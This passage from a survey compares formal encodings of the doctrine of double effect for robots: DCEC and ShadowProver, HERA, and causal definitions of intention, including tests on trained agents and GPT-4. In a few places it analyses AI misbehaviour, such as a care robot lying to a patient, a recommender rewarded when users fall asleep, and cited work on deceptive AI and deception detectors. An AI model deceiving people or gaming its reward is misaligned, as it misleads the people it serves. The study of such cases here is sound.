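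The English and the symbols also differ on intention. In English, the agent intends only the good effects, whereas the formula for F3a requires a single intended good effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add in a note that F2 should still hold when all the other good effects are removed. This condition would stop a robot from justifying a harm by benefits it was not aiming at, but the formulas do not include it. F4 covers every good effect, intended or not, so it is too strict in the same way as the program of Berreby and colleagues when a hospital uses the dead workman's organs.

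The fifth condition, F5, requires that if an act has bad effects, the agent would rather be in a different situation and not have to perform it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cited a 1988 article by the philosopher Haig Khatchadourian in support of this condition, and regarded it as an important part of how people use the doctrine. They left it out of the formal version because it requires reasoning about what an agent would do if circumstances were different, which is hard to compute.

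### What the intention conditions add

Two self-driving cars illustrate the role of F3b. They have the same utilities and available actions, and each has to hit either a human or a dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. If both hit the dog, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord count the ordinary car's act as complying with the doctrine and the other car's act as violating it. The program of Berreby and colleagues could not distinguish between the two acts.

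Hitting the human would presumably fail F2, so the dog-hating car in this example has no permissible act, though its designers would surely still want it to hit the dog. F3b is more useful for detecting a car with bad aims than for choosing what that car should do in an emergency.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that a robot's intentions can't always be worked out from its utilities, so a designer may have to supply them separately. Most people would assign a high utility to winning a million dollars, but few intend to win it, because they know they are unlikely to succeed. An intention depends at least on how good a result is and how likely the agent thinks it is to achieve that result, and the researchers leave open how these combine. A designer who wants to check a robot built in some other way therefore needs access to its intentions as well as its goals.

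### The horizon and the reach of a proof

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe the horizon H as a knob and state that raising it gives stronger versions of the doctrine. This is true of F3b and F4, which cover more harms when the horizon is later, but a later horizon can make F2 easier to satisfy. F2 adds up utility over every moment up to the horizon, so an act with a net benefit of only 0.01 per moment exceeds a threshold of 0.5 once the horizon is more than fifty moments away. Similarly, a painful vaccination might fail F2 with a horizon of one day and pass with a horizon of one year.

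They also consider stronger statements that a designer might want to prove. DCEC can express the claim that everything a robot does in a given situation complies with the doctrine. The version they used cannot express the claim that the robot complies in *all* situations, because "all" would have to range over sentences instead of objects. A proof can therefore cover untested acts and times, but each new situation needs its own proof.

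The robot itself may not know the result, either. The statement that an act complies is about what the premises prove, and it cannot be expressed in DCEC. The formulas therefore cannot express that a robot knows its act is permissible, or that a nurse knows that the robot knows this. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) restates F1 and F2 in terms of belief, so that the agent must believe that the act is not forbidden and that it does enough good. This version is suited to judging an agent that makes an honest mistake, but it protects the patient less, because a robot with false beliefs about a drug can meet both conditions while doing great harm.

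### Deleting a person from the premises

The event calculus has no symbol for one effect being a means to another, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had to define one, ▷. They remove the things involved in the bad effect, by deleting every premise that mentions any of them, and check whether the good effect still comes about. If it does, the harm was a side effect; otherwise it was a means.

The definition has two parts. For a fluent f, ⊙(f) is the set of all the names in it, including compound ones:

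```
⊙(hungry(jack))                 = {jack}
⊙(married(jack, sister(mary)))  = {jack, sister(mary), mary}
```

For a set of names θ, ⊗(Γ, θ) is the set of premises in Γ that contain none of those names. Suppose that the premises prove both a bad effect f at time t1 and a good effect g at a later time t2. Then f is a means to g if:

```
⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t2)
```

Here too the paper's formula does not match its explanation. It has Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) on the left, but ⊗ already stands for the premises that remain after the deletion. Subtracting them from Γ would leave only the sentences about the victim and remove the ones that put the trolley on its track. The explanation, again the same in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's IJCAI text, describes removing the formulas that contain the entities involved in f, and ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) does this without the subtraction.

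A shortened version of the trolley premises shows how the test works. P1 and P2 are the people in danger, and P3 is the person who dies if the agent acts:

| Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|
| The trolley is moving along track 1 | The trolley is moving along track 1 |
| P1 and P2 are ahead of it on track 1 | P1 and P2 are ahead of it on track 1 |
| ~~P3 is on track 2~~ | ~~The agent pushes P3 onto track 1, in front of P1 and P2~~ |
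| The agent switches the trolley to track 2 | |

The bad effect is that P3 is dead, so the test deletes the crossed-out sentences. In the switch case, the remaining premises still imply that the trolley goes down track 2 and that P1 and P2 survive, so P3's death counts as a side effect. In the bridge case, nothing in the remaining premises stops the trolley, so P1 and P2 die, and P3's death counts as a means.

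Like Thomson's test, this one removes the person, whereas Pereira and Saptawijaya's removes only the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test has to find names inside sentences, so it needs at least first-order logic. It can also delete more than Thomson's test. On the bridge, it removes the push along with P3, because the sentence about the push mentions him.

The test depends on the event calculus's assumption that things continue as they were unless the premises include an event that changes them. Deleting the push removes such an event, so the trolley's journey along track 1 becomes provable again. In ordinary logic, removing premises can never produce a new conclusion. If the premises without the push proved that P1 dies, the full set would prove it too, and would contradict itself by also proving that P1 survives.

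Each object must also have only one name. In the murder example, deleting every sentence with "Moe" would leave those that refer to Moe as the owner of the knife. For such cases the paper gives a longer definition, which also deletes sentences containing any name that the premises prove equal to one on the list. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord called the whole test a first cut and "far from perfect", noting that it gives strange results when the same object is involved in both effects.

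### ShadowProver

The theorem prover for DCEC cannot treat the operators as ordinary predicates, since this would bring back the contradiction about Moe. It would be possible to write out all the rules of DCEC in first-order logic and let an existing prover work through them, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord found this approach accurate and extremely slow. Their own program, ShadowProver, hides the modal sentences from a first-order prover called SNARK. Govindarajulu and colleagues later sketched the method for a small part of DCEC with operators for belief, obligation and goals:

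1. Replace each modal sentence in the premises and the goal with a single new symbol.
2. Ask the first-order prover for a proof of the goal, and stop if it finds one.
3. Otherwise, apply the modal rules to the original premises, and draw conclusions from the sentences inside each operator.
4. If this yields new premises, add them and return to step 1. If not, report failure.

In the murder example, the first step replaces "a knows that the owner of the knife is the killer" with a symbol such as A1, and "a knows that Moe is the killer" with A2. The first-order prover then receives A1, not-A2 and Moe = owner(knife). Because A1 is now a single symbol with no names inside it, the prover cannot substitute Moe for owner(knife), and no contradiction follows.

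The masking also hides some valid inferences, so the program has to alternate between the two kinds of reasoning. Suppose John believes that he is happy and believes that he is smiling, and the goal is to prove that he believes he is both. On the first pass, the two premises and the goal are three unrelated symbols, so the prover fails. The program then unmasks John's beliefs, derives "happy and smiling" from them, and adds "John believes that he is happy and smiling" to the premises. On the second pass, the goal is one of the premises, so the proof is immediate.

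As of 2019, Govindarajulu and colleagues had not proved that the algorithm is sound (it derives only what the rules allow) or complete (it finds every proof that exists). People can check a finished proof line by line, which limits the danger from unsoundness. Incompleteness is harder to detect, and it matters for F1 and F3b because an act passes each of these conditions if the prover finds no proof. Some searches will also run out of time, because no program can decide every question of provability in first-order logic. A designer could have the robot refuse to act after a failed search, but that would make F1 a stricter condition.

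### Two trolley simulations

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran their encoding on a switch case and a footbridge case with two people in danger instead of five. The trolley starts at position 0 of track 1 and moves one position per moment toward P1 at position 4 and P2 at position 5. In the switch case, P3 is at position 3 of track 2, and the agent can move the trolley from position 3 of track 1 to the start of track 2. In the footbridge case, the agent can push P3 onto position 3 of track 1, which stops the trolley and kills him. A death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and the threshold γ is 0.5.

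The premises also include a duty to save both P1 and P2. From this duty, the rule described earlier derives the intention that neither die. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred the agent to work out the duty from more basic premises, but pointed out that experimenters often explicitly tell human subjects to save the people on the track. The duty does not fit the paper's grammar for DCEC, in which an agent can be obliged only to perform or not to perform an action. The 2019 paper uses a looser grammar that allows a duty to bring about a result.

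The program simulated each case twice, with and without the action, and then checked the conditions. These are the reported sizes and times:

| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the premises | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result for F4 | Passes | Fails |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together, bringing the total to about 4.2 seconds. Checking F4 took nine times as long for the switch as for the push, presumably because one harmful means is enough to fail the check, while passing it requires checking every pair of effects. The program permits throwing the switch and forbids the push, as the doctrine does.

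F2 needs more care than the paper gives it. Its formula counts only what the act initiates and terminates, and throwing the switch does not *terminate* the deaths of P1 and P2, because they are not dead yet. The result depends on how one fills in the two sets, counting each death once:

| What counts as an effect of throwing the switch | Net utility |
|---|---|
| Only its direct effect, that the trolley is on track 2 | 0 |
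| Everything that happens later because of it, including P3's death | −1 |
| The difference from what would have happened without it | −1 + 2 = +1 |

Only the last total is above 0.5. Reaching it requires adding to α_T the deaths that the action prevents, which the program can find only by comparing the action with doing nothing. The paired simulations suggest that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program makes this comparison, although the formula does not include it. (The outer sum in F2 repeats the count for each moment, which makes the total larger still.) F3a needs the same correction because the utility function has no positive values, so the only good effect the agent could intend is the prevention of a death.

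Govindarajulu and Bringsjord thus accept the second simulation that Berreby and colleagues had avoided. Running a second simulation is simpler than defining prevention, but it makes "doing nothing" part of the doctrine. The meaning of "doing nothing" is clear enough for a bystander at a switch, but for a robot already driving a car, somebody has to decide whether it means braking, steering straight ahead or switching off.

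The threshold also applies to the difference between lives saved and lives lost, not to their ratio. Saving two people while causing one death gives +1, and so does saving 1,000 while causing 999 deaths. Both exceed 0.5, although few people would call the second gain a proportionate reason for the harm. Saving one person while causing one death gives 0 and fails, whereas Berreby and colleagues' program allows it.

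### How much work the intention conditions did

The two simulations differ only in F4. The agent that pushes P3 in front of the trolley therefore passes F3b, so under the formulas it does not intend his death. On most readings of the doctrine, the push should also fail F3b. In DCEC the agent intends only what the rule derives from its duties, plus any intentions the programmer adds. No rule leads from intending to save two people to intending the steps in the plan for saving them.

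Adding such a rule requires care. Agents in DCEC believe everything that follows from their beliefs. If they also intended everything they believed would follow from their aims, the bystander at the switch would intend the death on the side track, and the doctrine's distinction between intended and foreseen harm would disappear. A useful rule would have to make agents intend the means to their ends but not the side effects. The 2017 encoding instead uses F4 to separate means from side effects.

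This affects Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's claim that their version, through its means condition, also covers Kamm's principle of triple effect. In their summary, triple effect allows an agent to use a harm as long as the agent does not explicitly intend it. The natural way to obtain this weaker principle is to drop F4 and keep the other conditions. But the push fails only F4, so without it the program would permit pushing P3 off the bridge, which Kamm's principle is supposed to forbid. The published simulations do not include the loop case, for which Kamm devised the principle.

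Berreby and colleagues' objection to hand-written labels still partly applies to this encoding. The program derives the means relation from a description of the tracks, but it derives the intention in one step from a duty that the programmer wrote for that scenario. That duty covers P1 and P2 but not P3. By the same rule, a duty to keep all three alive would give the agent an intention it cannot carry out.

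The encoding also treats every premise as certain. A real robot would have only a probability that the trolley will stop or that someone is standing on the track. *Strength Factors* (2017), by the same two researchers, proposes a way to add uncertainty to this kind of logic.

### The missing fifth condition

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord returned to F5 in their paper on counterfactual conditionals, which are statements about what would be true if something were different. They split F5 into two conditions. The agent must desire to be in a different situation (C5a), and must believe that in a different situation it would not perform the act (C5b).

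The ordinary "if" of first-order logic is no use for C5b. A sentence of the form "if φ then ψ" is true there whenever φ is false. An agent in a trolley case knows that it is not in some other situation, so it could prove anything at all about what it would do in one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore defined a new connective, ↪. Leaving aside statements φ that contradict themselves, premises Γ prove φ ↪ ψ if there is some selection Γ′ from Γ such that:

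1. Γ′ is consistent with φ;
2. Γ′ and φ together prove ψ.

One of their test problems has the premises that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. Supposing that Socrates is not mortal requires giving up a premise. If we keep the general law and drop the premise about Socrates, it follows that he is not human. The program can therefore prove that if Socrates were not mortal, he would not be human. It cannot prove that a contradiction would follow, although it could with the ordinary "if".

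However, the definition accepts too many counterfactuals, because it requires only that *some* selection of premises work. One could instead keep the premise that Socrates is human and drop the general law. That selection is also consistent with his not being mortal, and it proves that he would still be human. The same premises thus support two opposite counterfactuals. A proof of C5b shows that one subset of the agent's beliefs supports the claim that it would act differently elsewhere, but another subset may support the opposite claim.

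With the new connective, the two halves of the condition become:

- **C5a:** The agent believes that it is in situation σ. It desires to be in a different situation, one that offers at least one act that is not forbidden, starts nothing bad and ends nothing good.
- **C5b:** The agent believes that, if it were in a situation of that kind, it would not perform the act that double effect permits in σ.

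The program derived both from axioms about situations and from common knowledge that agents should perform only acts that are not forbidden and will choose an act with purely good effects when they are not in a dilemma. These premises assume that every agent has the right attitude. A robot that welcomed the dilemma would fail the condition only if a programmer had first described that robot differently, so the derivation shows that a decent agent can meet the condition but does little to identify a bad one.

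The proofs took about 0.78 seconds for C5a and 8.4 seconds for C5b, more than twice as long as all the reported steps of the two original simulations combined. The search is slow because the program may have to try every selection of premises, and there are about 550 billion possible selections from 39 premises. For each selection, it also checks consistency by looking for a contradiction until it reaches a time limit. In a separate test on 16 small problems with between 2 and 15 premises, true counterfactuals took 2.5 seconds on average and at most 11 seconds.

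The two papers also make different assumptions about whether extra premises can cancel a conclusion. The later one assumes they cannot when it shows that its connective ↪ has several desirable properties. The means test in F4 relies on such cancellation, because adding the push to the premises has to cancel the conclusion that P1 dies. The results about ↪ therefore may not hold in a system that checks all five conditions at once.

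## Encodings as causal models, and formal definitions of intention

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's counterfactuals could give opposite answers about Socrates because nothing in their definition settled which premise to give up. Causal models avoid this. They describe a situation with one equation per variable, and to suppose that a variable had a different value is to replace its equation and keep all the others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe the switch case with three variables. A is 1 if the bystander pulls the lever and 0 otherwise, O1 is 1 if the five people die, and O2 is 1 if the man on the side track dies:

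```
O1 = 1 − A
O2 = A
```

These are structural equations. Unlike ordinary equations, they have a direction, because the variables on the right cause the one on the left. For example, pulling the lever determines who dies, but a death does not move the lever. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and recalculates everything that depends on that variable.

If the bystander pulls the lever, then A = 1, O1 = 0 and O2 = 1. Setting A to 0 changes O1 to 1 and O2 to 0, so pulling the lever is a but-for cause of both the five people's survival and the man's death. If A stays at 1 and O2 is set to 0, as if the man had jumped clear, O1 remains 0 because its equation does not contain O2. The man's death is not a but-for cause of the rescue, so it is a side effect. Pereira and Saptawijaya's later programs apply much the same test when they disable a rule and check whether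 the goal still follows.

### From Bentzen's semantics to HERA

Martin Mose Bentzen, a philosopher at the Technical University of Denmark, used equations of this kind to encode double effect in 2016, taking up a dilemma that Alan Winfield and colleagues had studied with robots. *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (Bentzen, 2016) combines two existing theories. A logic of agency called STIT (for "seeing to it that") provides agents who each choose one of several actions at a single moment. Judea Pearl's theory of causality provides a graph without loops, in which the actions come first and their consequences follow. Once every agent has chosen, the equations determine the consequences. Bentzen also gave each action a set of intended consequences. An action complies with double effect if a certain formula is true in the model, and a program can check this by calculating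 values instead of searching for a proof.

Bentzen reserved double effect for robots in disasters and military settings. For most civilian robots, including self-driving cars, he preferred a Pareto principle, under which an action should improve matters for most of those involved without making anyone worse off. He reserved simple utilitarianism for very remote cases. He acknowledged that precise criteria for telling these contexts apart are difficult to find.

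In the same year, Bentzen and Felix Lindner of the University of Freiburg started the HERA project (for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents"). In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) describe the project's software library, which they also installed in a robot called IMMANUEL. A programmer gives the library the available actions, the possible consequences with an equation for each, a whole-number utility for every action and consequence, and a list of what each action is intended to achieve. The library then checks the actions against several principles. If the principles give different results, the robot can pause and ask a human.

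An action passes HERA's version of double effect if it meets five conditions:

1. The action's own utility is zero or more.
2. No intended consequence has negative utility.
3. At least one intended consequence has positive utility.
4. No consequence with negative utility is a but-for cause of one with positive utility.
5. The utilities of the action's direct consequences add up to more than zero.

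A consequence is direct if the action is a but-for cause of it. Read literally, the definition covers only variables that become true. The only direct consequence of throwing the switch would then be the man's death, and the action would fail the fifth condition. To produce the verdicts that Lindner and colleagues report, HERA must also count the five deaths that do *not* happen. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's utility formula has a similar gap.

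### A trolley, a boat and a lie

Lindner and colleagues apply the principles to three dilemmas. The first is the switch case. In the second, an overloaded boat is about to sink, and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the heaviest person into the sea. In the third, a care robot cannot get the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise, so it tells him falsely that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. With names in place of the paper's numbered variables, the equations are:

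```
Trolley   one_dies     := switch
          five_die     := not switch

Boat      sinks        := not throw
          heavy_dies   := throw or sinks
          three_die    := sinks

Lie       false_belief := lie
          motivated    := false_belief
          exercises    := motivated
          healthy      := exercises
```

Each death has a utility of −1 and each survival +1. Mr. Smith's false belief has a utility of −1, his good health +5 and his poor health −5. The intended results are the survival of the five, the survival of the three, and Mr. Smith's good health.

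Throwing the switch has a total utility of −1 + 5 = 4, and refraining has 1 − 5 = −4, so the utilitarian principle requires throwing it. HERA's Pareto principle forbids an option only if another dominates it. One option dominates another if it keeps all the other's good consequences, adds no new bad ones, and improves on it in some respect. In the trolley case, someone dies under each option who would survive under the other, so neither dominates and the principle permits both. Double effect permits throwing the switch because the aim is good, the death is not a means, and the direct consequences have a total utility of 4.

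The lie also has a total of 4, compared with −5 for honesty. But if we set false_belief to false, Mr. Smith is no longer motivated, does not exercise and is not healthy. The false belief is a but-for cause of his health, so the lie fails the fourth condition. A programmer who thinks that lying is wrong in itself can assign the −1 to the lie instead, and the lie then fails the first condition.

These are the published verdicts:

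| | Throw switch | Refrain | Throw person overboard | Refrain | Lie | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permitted | Not applicable | Permitted | Not applicable | Forbidden | Not applicable |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |

Bentzen had recommended his Pareto principle as stricter than double effect. HERA's version is the most lenient of the three, since it forbids only one of the six options. It requires only that an action be better in some respect than each alternative, whereas Bentzen's required the action to leave everyone at least as well off.

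The entries for refraining are open to question. Lindner and colleagues also write that double effect permits refraining from using the switch and from telling the lie, but the five conditions, applied literally, forbid this, because refraining aims at nothing good and has no direct consequences whose utilities could exceed zero. The robot would then have no permissible way of dealing with Mr. Smith.

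Refraining has no consequences because it is a separate variable that none of the equations mentions. In *Formal Ethics for Social Robots*, Bentzen (2017) gives the example of a hacked self-driving vehicle that an agent can stop by pushing a small car, saving four people. If the agent refrains and the four die, setting "refrain" to false still leaves "push" false, and they die anyway. Refraining is therefore not a but-for cause of their deaths. Modelled this way, a hospital robot that refrained from replacing an empty drip would never cause harm.

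### Why HERA permits throwing a person overboard

Lindner and colleagues argue that the heaviest person would have died anyway, in response to the objection that throwing him into the sea looks like a clear case of using someone as a means. Setting "throw" to false makes the boat sink, and heavy_dies remains true. The throw is therefore not a but-for cause of his death, so HERA leaves the death out of the direct consequences, which total 3.

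This explains how the throw passes the fifth condition, but the throw would pass the fourth even if the man were not doomed. Suppose a second boat is close enough to rescue him, and only him, if the first one sinks. His equation becomes heavy_dies := throw, and the throw now kills someone who would have lived. But the other three survive because he is no longer on board, whatever happens to him in the water, so his death is still not a means to their survival. The direct consequences total −1 + 3 = 2, and HERA permits the throw again. If the programmer added a variable for being thrown into the sea, gave it a negative utility, and made it the reason the boat stays afloat, HERA would forbid the throw in both versions. This dependence on the choice of variables is another form of Foot's closeness problem.

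But-for causation is also a doubtful test when a second cause would have produced the same effect without the first, as Billy's rock would have. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's fuller definition of causation, which Lindner and colleagues considered unnecessary for their paper, lets us change the act while holding some other variables at their actual values. The boat did not sink. If we hold that fixed and remove the throw, the heaviest person lives, so the throw did cause his death.

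Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner account for the fact that the man was doomed with a separate measure, degree of blameworthiness, which depends on how much more likely an act makes a harm than some alternative would have. Here the death is certain either way, so the crew's degree of blameworthiness for it is zero. On this account, the crew killed the man, and their excuse is that he could not have been saved. This seems a better description than HERA's.

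### Learning what is good

HERA needs a utility for every consequence, and Lindner and colleagues show how a robot could learn part of this from people's reactions. In their example, adapted from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, a robot does not know whether to kill three people or bake them a cake, because it does not know whether deaths are good or bad, or whether cakes are. It first gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. It assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and a bad thing with probability 0.2, and that they condemn a good thing with probability 0.2 and a bad thing with probability 0.8.

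The robot then sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death. The probability it assigns to deaths being bad and cakes being good rises to 0.64. Under double effect, it is now 80% confident that baking is permissible and 20% confident that killing is. Under the Pareto principle, the figures are 96% and 36%. The robot is more confident that killing is permissible under the Pareto principle because, if deaths and cakes are both bad, they are bad in different respects, so neither option dominates the other.

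The robot learns only whether each thing is good or bad. The programmer has already decided how much each thing counts, for example that three deaths count three times as much as a cake. Lindner and colleagues left uncertainty about causes and intentions to future work.

### Deriving intentions from preferences

HERA places few restrictions on the list of intentions. The list must include the act, be consistent, and contain only consequences that the act influences. In the third dilemma, the list contains Mr. Smith's health but not his false belief, although the plan depends on his believing the lie.

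Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner calculate intentions instead. Their basic idea is that an agent intends a result if it would have had no reason to prefer the act had the result been guaranteed anyway. The calculation needs the probabilities the agent assigns to different causal models and circumstances, a utility for every complete outcome, and a reference set REF(a), which contains the alternatives with which to compare an act a. With EU for expected utility, the definition is:

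```
An agent intends to affect the variables in O by doing a
if there is a set S that includes O, such that:

(a)  EU(a)  ≤  EU(b, with S fixed at the values a would produce)
     for some alternative b in REF(a)

(b)  no smaller set contained in S satisfies (a)
```

In the switch case, let each death cost 1. The only alternative to pulling the lever is leaving it alone:

| What is guaranteed | Pull | Do not pull |
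|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −5 |
| The five survive | −1 | 0 |
| The man on the side track dies | −1 | −6 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

Without guarantees, pulling the lever is better. If the survival of the five is guaranteed, leaving the lever alone becomes better, so the agent intends to affect their survival. Guaranteeing the man's death gives the agent no reason to leave the lever alone. Guaranteeing both outcomes makes the options equal, but condition (b) excludes this pair because guaranteeing the survival of the five is enough by itself to change which option is better. The agent therefore does not intend the man's death.

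Suppose the bystander hates the man and assigns +2 to his death. Pulling gives 2 and not pulling gives −5. If only the survival of the five is guaranteed, not pulling gives 0, which is worse than 2. If only the man's death is guaranteed, not pulling gives −3. The options become equal only when both are guaranteed, so this bystander intends both. None of the earlier encodings could derive this difference on its own.

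Definitions that examine each result separately give the wrong answer when an agent has several motives. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would still plant it to kill Sibella if Rufus were going to die anyway, and to kill Rufus if Sibella were, so on the simple definition he intends neither death. The set S solves this by grouping the two deaths, because he would have no reason to plant the bomb only if both were guaranteed.

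Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then define the intended result as the best one that the agent considers possible. For example, a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the operation fails.

The definition also counts means as intended. In the case of Mr. Smith, if his false belief were guaranteed, he would exercise and become healthy without the lie, so refraining would score 4, the same as lying. The robot therefore intends the false belief, and with this calculated list the lie would fail HERA's second condition as well as its fourth. The modal encoding had no rule for inferring that an agent who intends an end also intends the means.

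However, adding the calculation to HERA would require a second set of utilities. HERA's utilities determine which consequences are good and bad, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's describe what the agent wants. If the hateful bystander's +2 were used for both, the man's death would count as good, and intending it would not violate the second condition.

### Alternatives and variables

The reference set can change what an agent counts as intending. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a philanthropist, Daniel, who values each school and each clinic at 1. One programme supports five schools and four clinics, and another supports two schools and five clinics. Each costs him 1 in overheads. He chooses the first, for a net value of 8. If the reference set includes the second programme, he intends to affect only the schools, because with five schools guaranteed he would switch to the second and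 get 9. If the reference set includes only doing nothing, he intends to affect both schools and clinics.

In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, an agent can save George, or can save Tom and Jim but ruin a pair of new shoes. The agent saves George. If this is compared only with doing nothing, the agent's only intention is to save him. The wish to protect the shoes appears only if the reference set, the alternatives used for comparison, also includes saving Tom and Jim. They therefore suggest including what society regards as the moral choice. This is circular for a robot that is supposed to work out the moral choice.

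The choice of variables matters just as much. For the loop case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use one variable for the trolley hitting the man, one for his death, and one for the trolley stopping before it reaches the five. The hit causes the other two. With the same utilities as before, if the hit were guaranteed, not pulling would be as good as pulling, at −1 each. If the death were guaranteed without the hit, not pulling would have a utility of −6. The agent therefore intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If the modeller leaves out the hit and writes that the death stops the trolley, the agent intends to kill him.

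Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the second model appropriate for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. This at least gives a reason for choosing one model over the other, and *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) had already called for principles to justify such choices. But a programmer can still add a variable in order to excuse the robot.

### Intention in trained systems

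A robot that has learned its behaviour from data may have no equations or utilities that anyone can read. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) adapted the causal definition to such systems and corrected its last step. For example, suppose a program recommends videos and earns a reward while the user watches. It earns the most when users fall asleep with the app running, which sometimes happens but which the program cannot cause. Because this is the best possible result, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the program intends users to "watch" only by falling asleep.

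Ward and colleagues instead ask in which circumstances the guarantee has to apply. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the five people on the track will jump clear. Pulling the lever still scores −1, and not pulling scores 0.8 × −5 = −4. Guaranteeing their survival in the circumstances where they do not jump is enough, because this raises the score for not pulling to 0. The agent therefore intentionally saves them only if they do not jump. They also proved that, on their definition, an agent intentionally causes only what its decision actually causes according to its own model of the world, so a robot that does not know its patient is allergic to penicillin cannot intend the allergic reaction.

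A second definition applies when nobody knows the agent's beliefs or utilities. Under this definition, an outcome is intended if the agent changes its behaviour once the outcome is guaranteed. The two definitions agree if the agent chooses optimally however its surroundings change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

One test used agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. An agent that had always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level kept running there even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not its reason for running. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, which meant that it intended to get the coin.

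Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The behavioural definition implies that it had intended to get the user an ambulance. Such a test can easily fail. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. It more likely refused because the extra sentence drew attention to the danger.

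However, a prompt cannot guarantee an outcome without also telling the model something. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), context easily changes what language models believe, and they readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) adds that behaviour does not reveal an objective of the model's own if its training, its prompt or the surrounding software already explains the behaviour. This second problem is less serious for a double-effect check, because a robot that deceives a patient when its prompt requires it to is still using the deception as a means.

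Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, do not require the agent to be rational. They compare what happens when the agent acts with what would have happened otherwise, and ask which effects the action depends on. If people smoke for pleasure, removing the pleasure will change their behaviour, but removing the tar deposits will not. The switch case has the same structure, with one act and two separate effects. They proved that experiments can identify the agent's goal in simple cases of this kind. One would make the five safe and see whether the bystander still pulls the lever, then do the same for the man on the side track. The direction of any change also matters, because a careful bystander also responds to a harm he is trying to avoid.

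Their method assumes that the agent knows the true causal structure. For more complex or disputed systems, they propose taking the agent's state of knowledge into account and cite *Intents in Actions* by Halpern and Friedenberg (2025), which appeared at a conference on AI and law.

### What designers would have to supply

| | Values | Alternatives | Beliefs | Source of the intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
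| HERA | A number for each act and consequence | All the options | None in the basic version | The programmer's list |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | The agent's utility for each complete outcome | A reference set of acts | Probabilities of causal models and circumstances | Calculation |
| Ward and colleagues, first definition | The agent's utilities | A reference set of policies | The agent's own causal model | Calculation |
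| Ward and colleagues, behavioural definition | None | None | None, but testers need a causal model of the surroundings | Experiments on the agent |
| Compagno and Zennaro | None | None | The true causal structure, which the agent is assumed to know | Experiments on the agent |

The designers of a robot that plans its actions could supply much of this, because the robot already has a list of actions, a model of their effects and a score to maximise. A program could calculate the robot's intentions from the same data the robot uses to choose its actions. This is more reliable than listing the intentions by hand, since the designers might list what they hoped the robot would aim at. They would still have to choose the reference set and the variables, and they would need a separate scale for moral value. Searching for a smallest set S can also be slow, though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect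 it to be manageable if only a few outcomes matter to the agent.

Many trained agents are "model-free", meaning they learn which actions earn rewards in which situations without predicting what those actions will cause. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) nevertheless attributes a form of intention to such agents, comparing them to people who act quickly and automatically, and warns that some laws cannot be enforced if nobody may attribute intent to an algorithm. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) instead applies Ward and colleagues' idea to the design, counting an outcome as intentional if developers structured the algorithm in a certain way to cause it. This is easier to establish, but it concerns the developers' reasons and would not distinguish between two acts by the same robot.

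Testers can experiment on behaviour in a simulator, where they can place the coin or rescue the five as often as they like. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a method for investigating an agent after the event. The method calculates scores for intention and agency from a record of what happened and, if these are inconclusive, generates similar scenarios until there is enough evidence or it reaches a limit. This could help a court or an accident investigator, but a robot that checks its conditions before acting needs the answer in advance, for the situation it is actually in.

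Designers also have to choose between the law's notion of intention and the doctrine's. Ashton (2021) considers a man who plants a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, he does not directly intend to kill the people on board, because he would still want the plane destroyed if they were going to die anyway. English law can treat such deaths as intended because they are virtually certain, and Ashton extends the formal definition to include this "oblique" intent. But in the trolley case, the death on the side track is just as certain when the bystander pulls the lever, so a robot that used the extended definition in its double-effect check could not pull it. Under the narrower definition, the robot may pull the lever, and the proportionality condition rules out the bomb because an insurance payment does not justify the deaths.

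## Encodings of Kant's universal law: a principle without a list of forbidden acts

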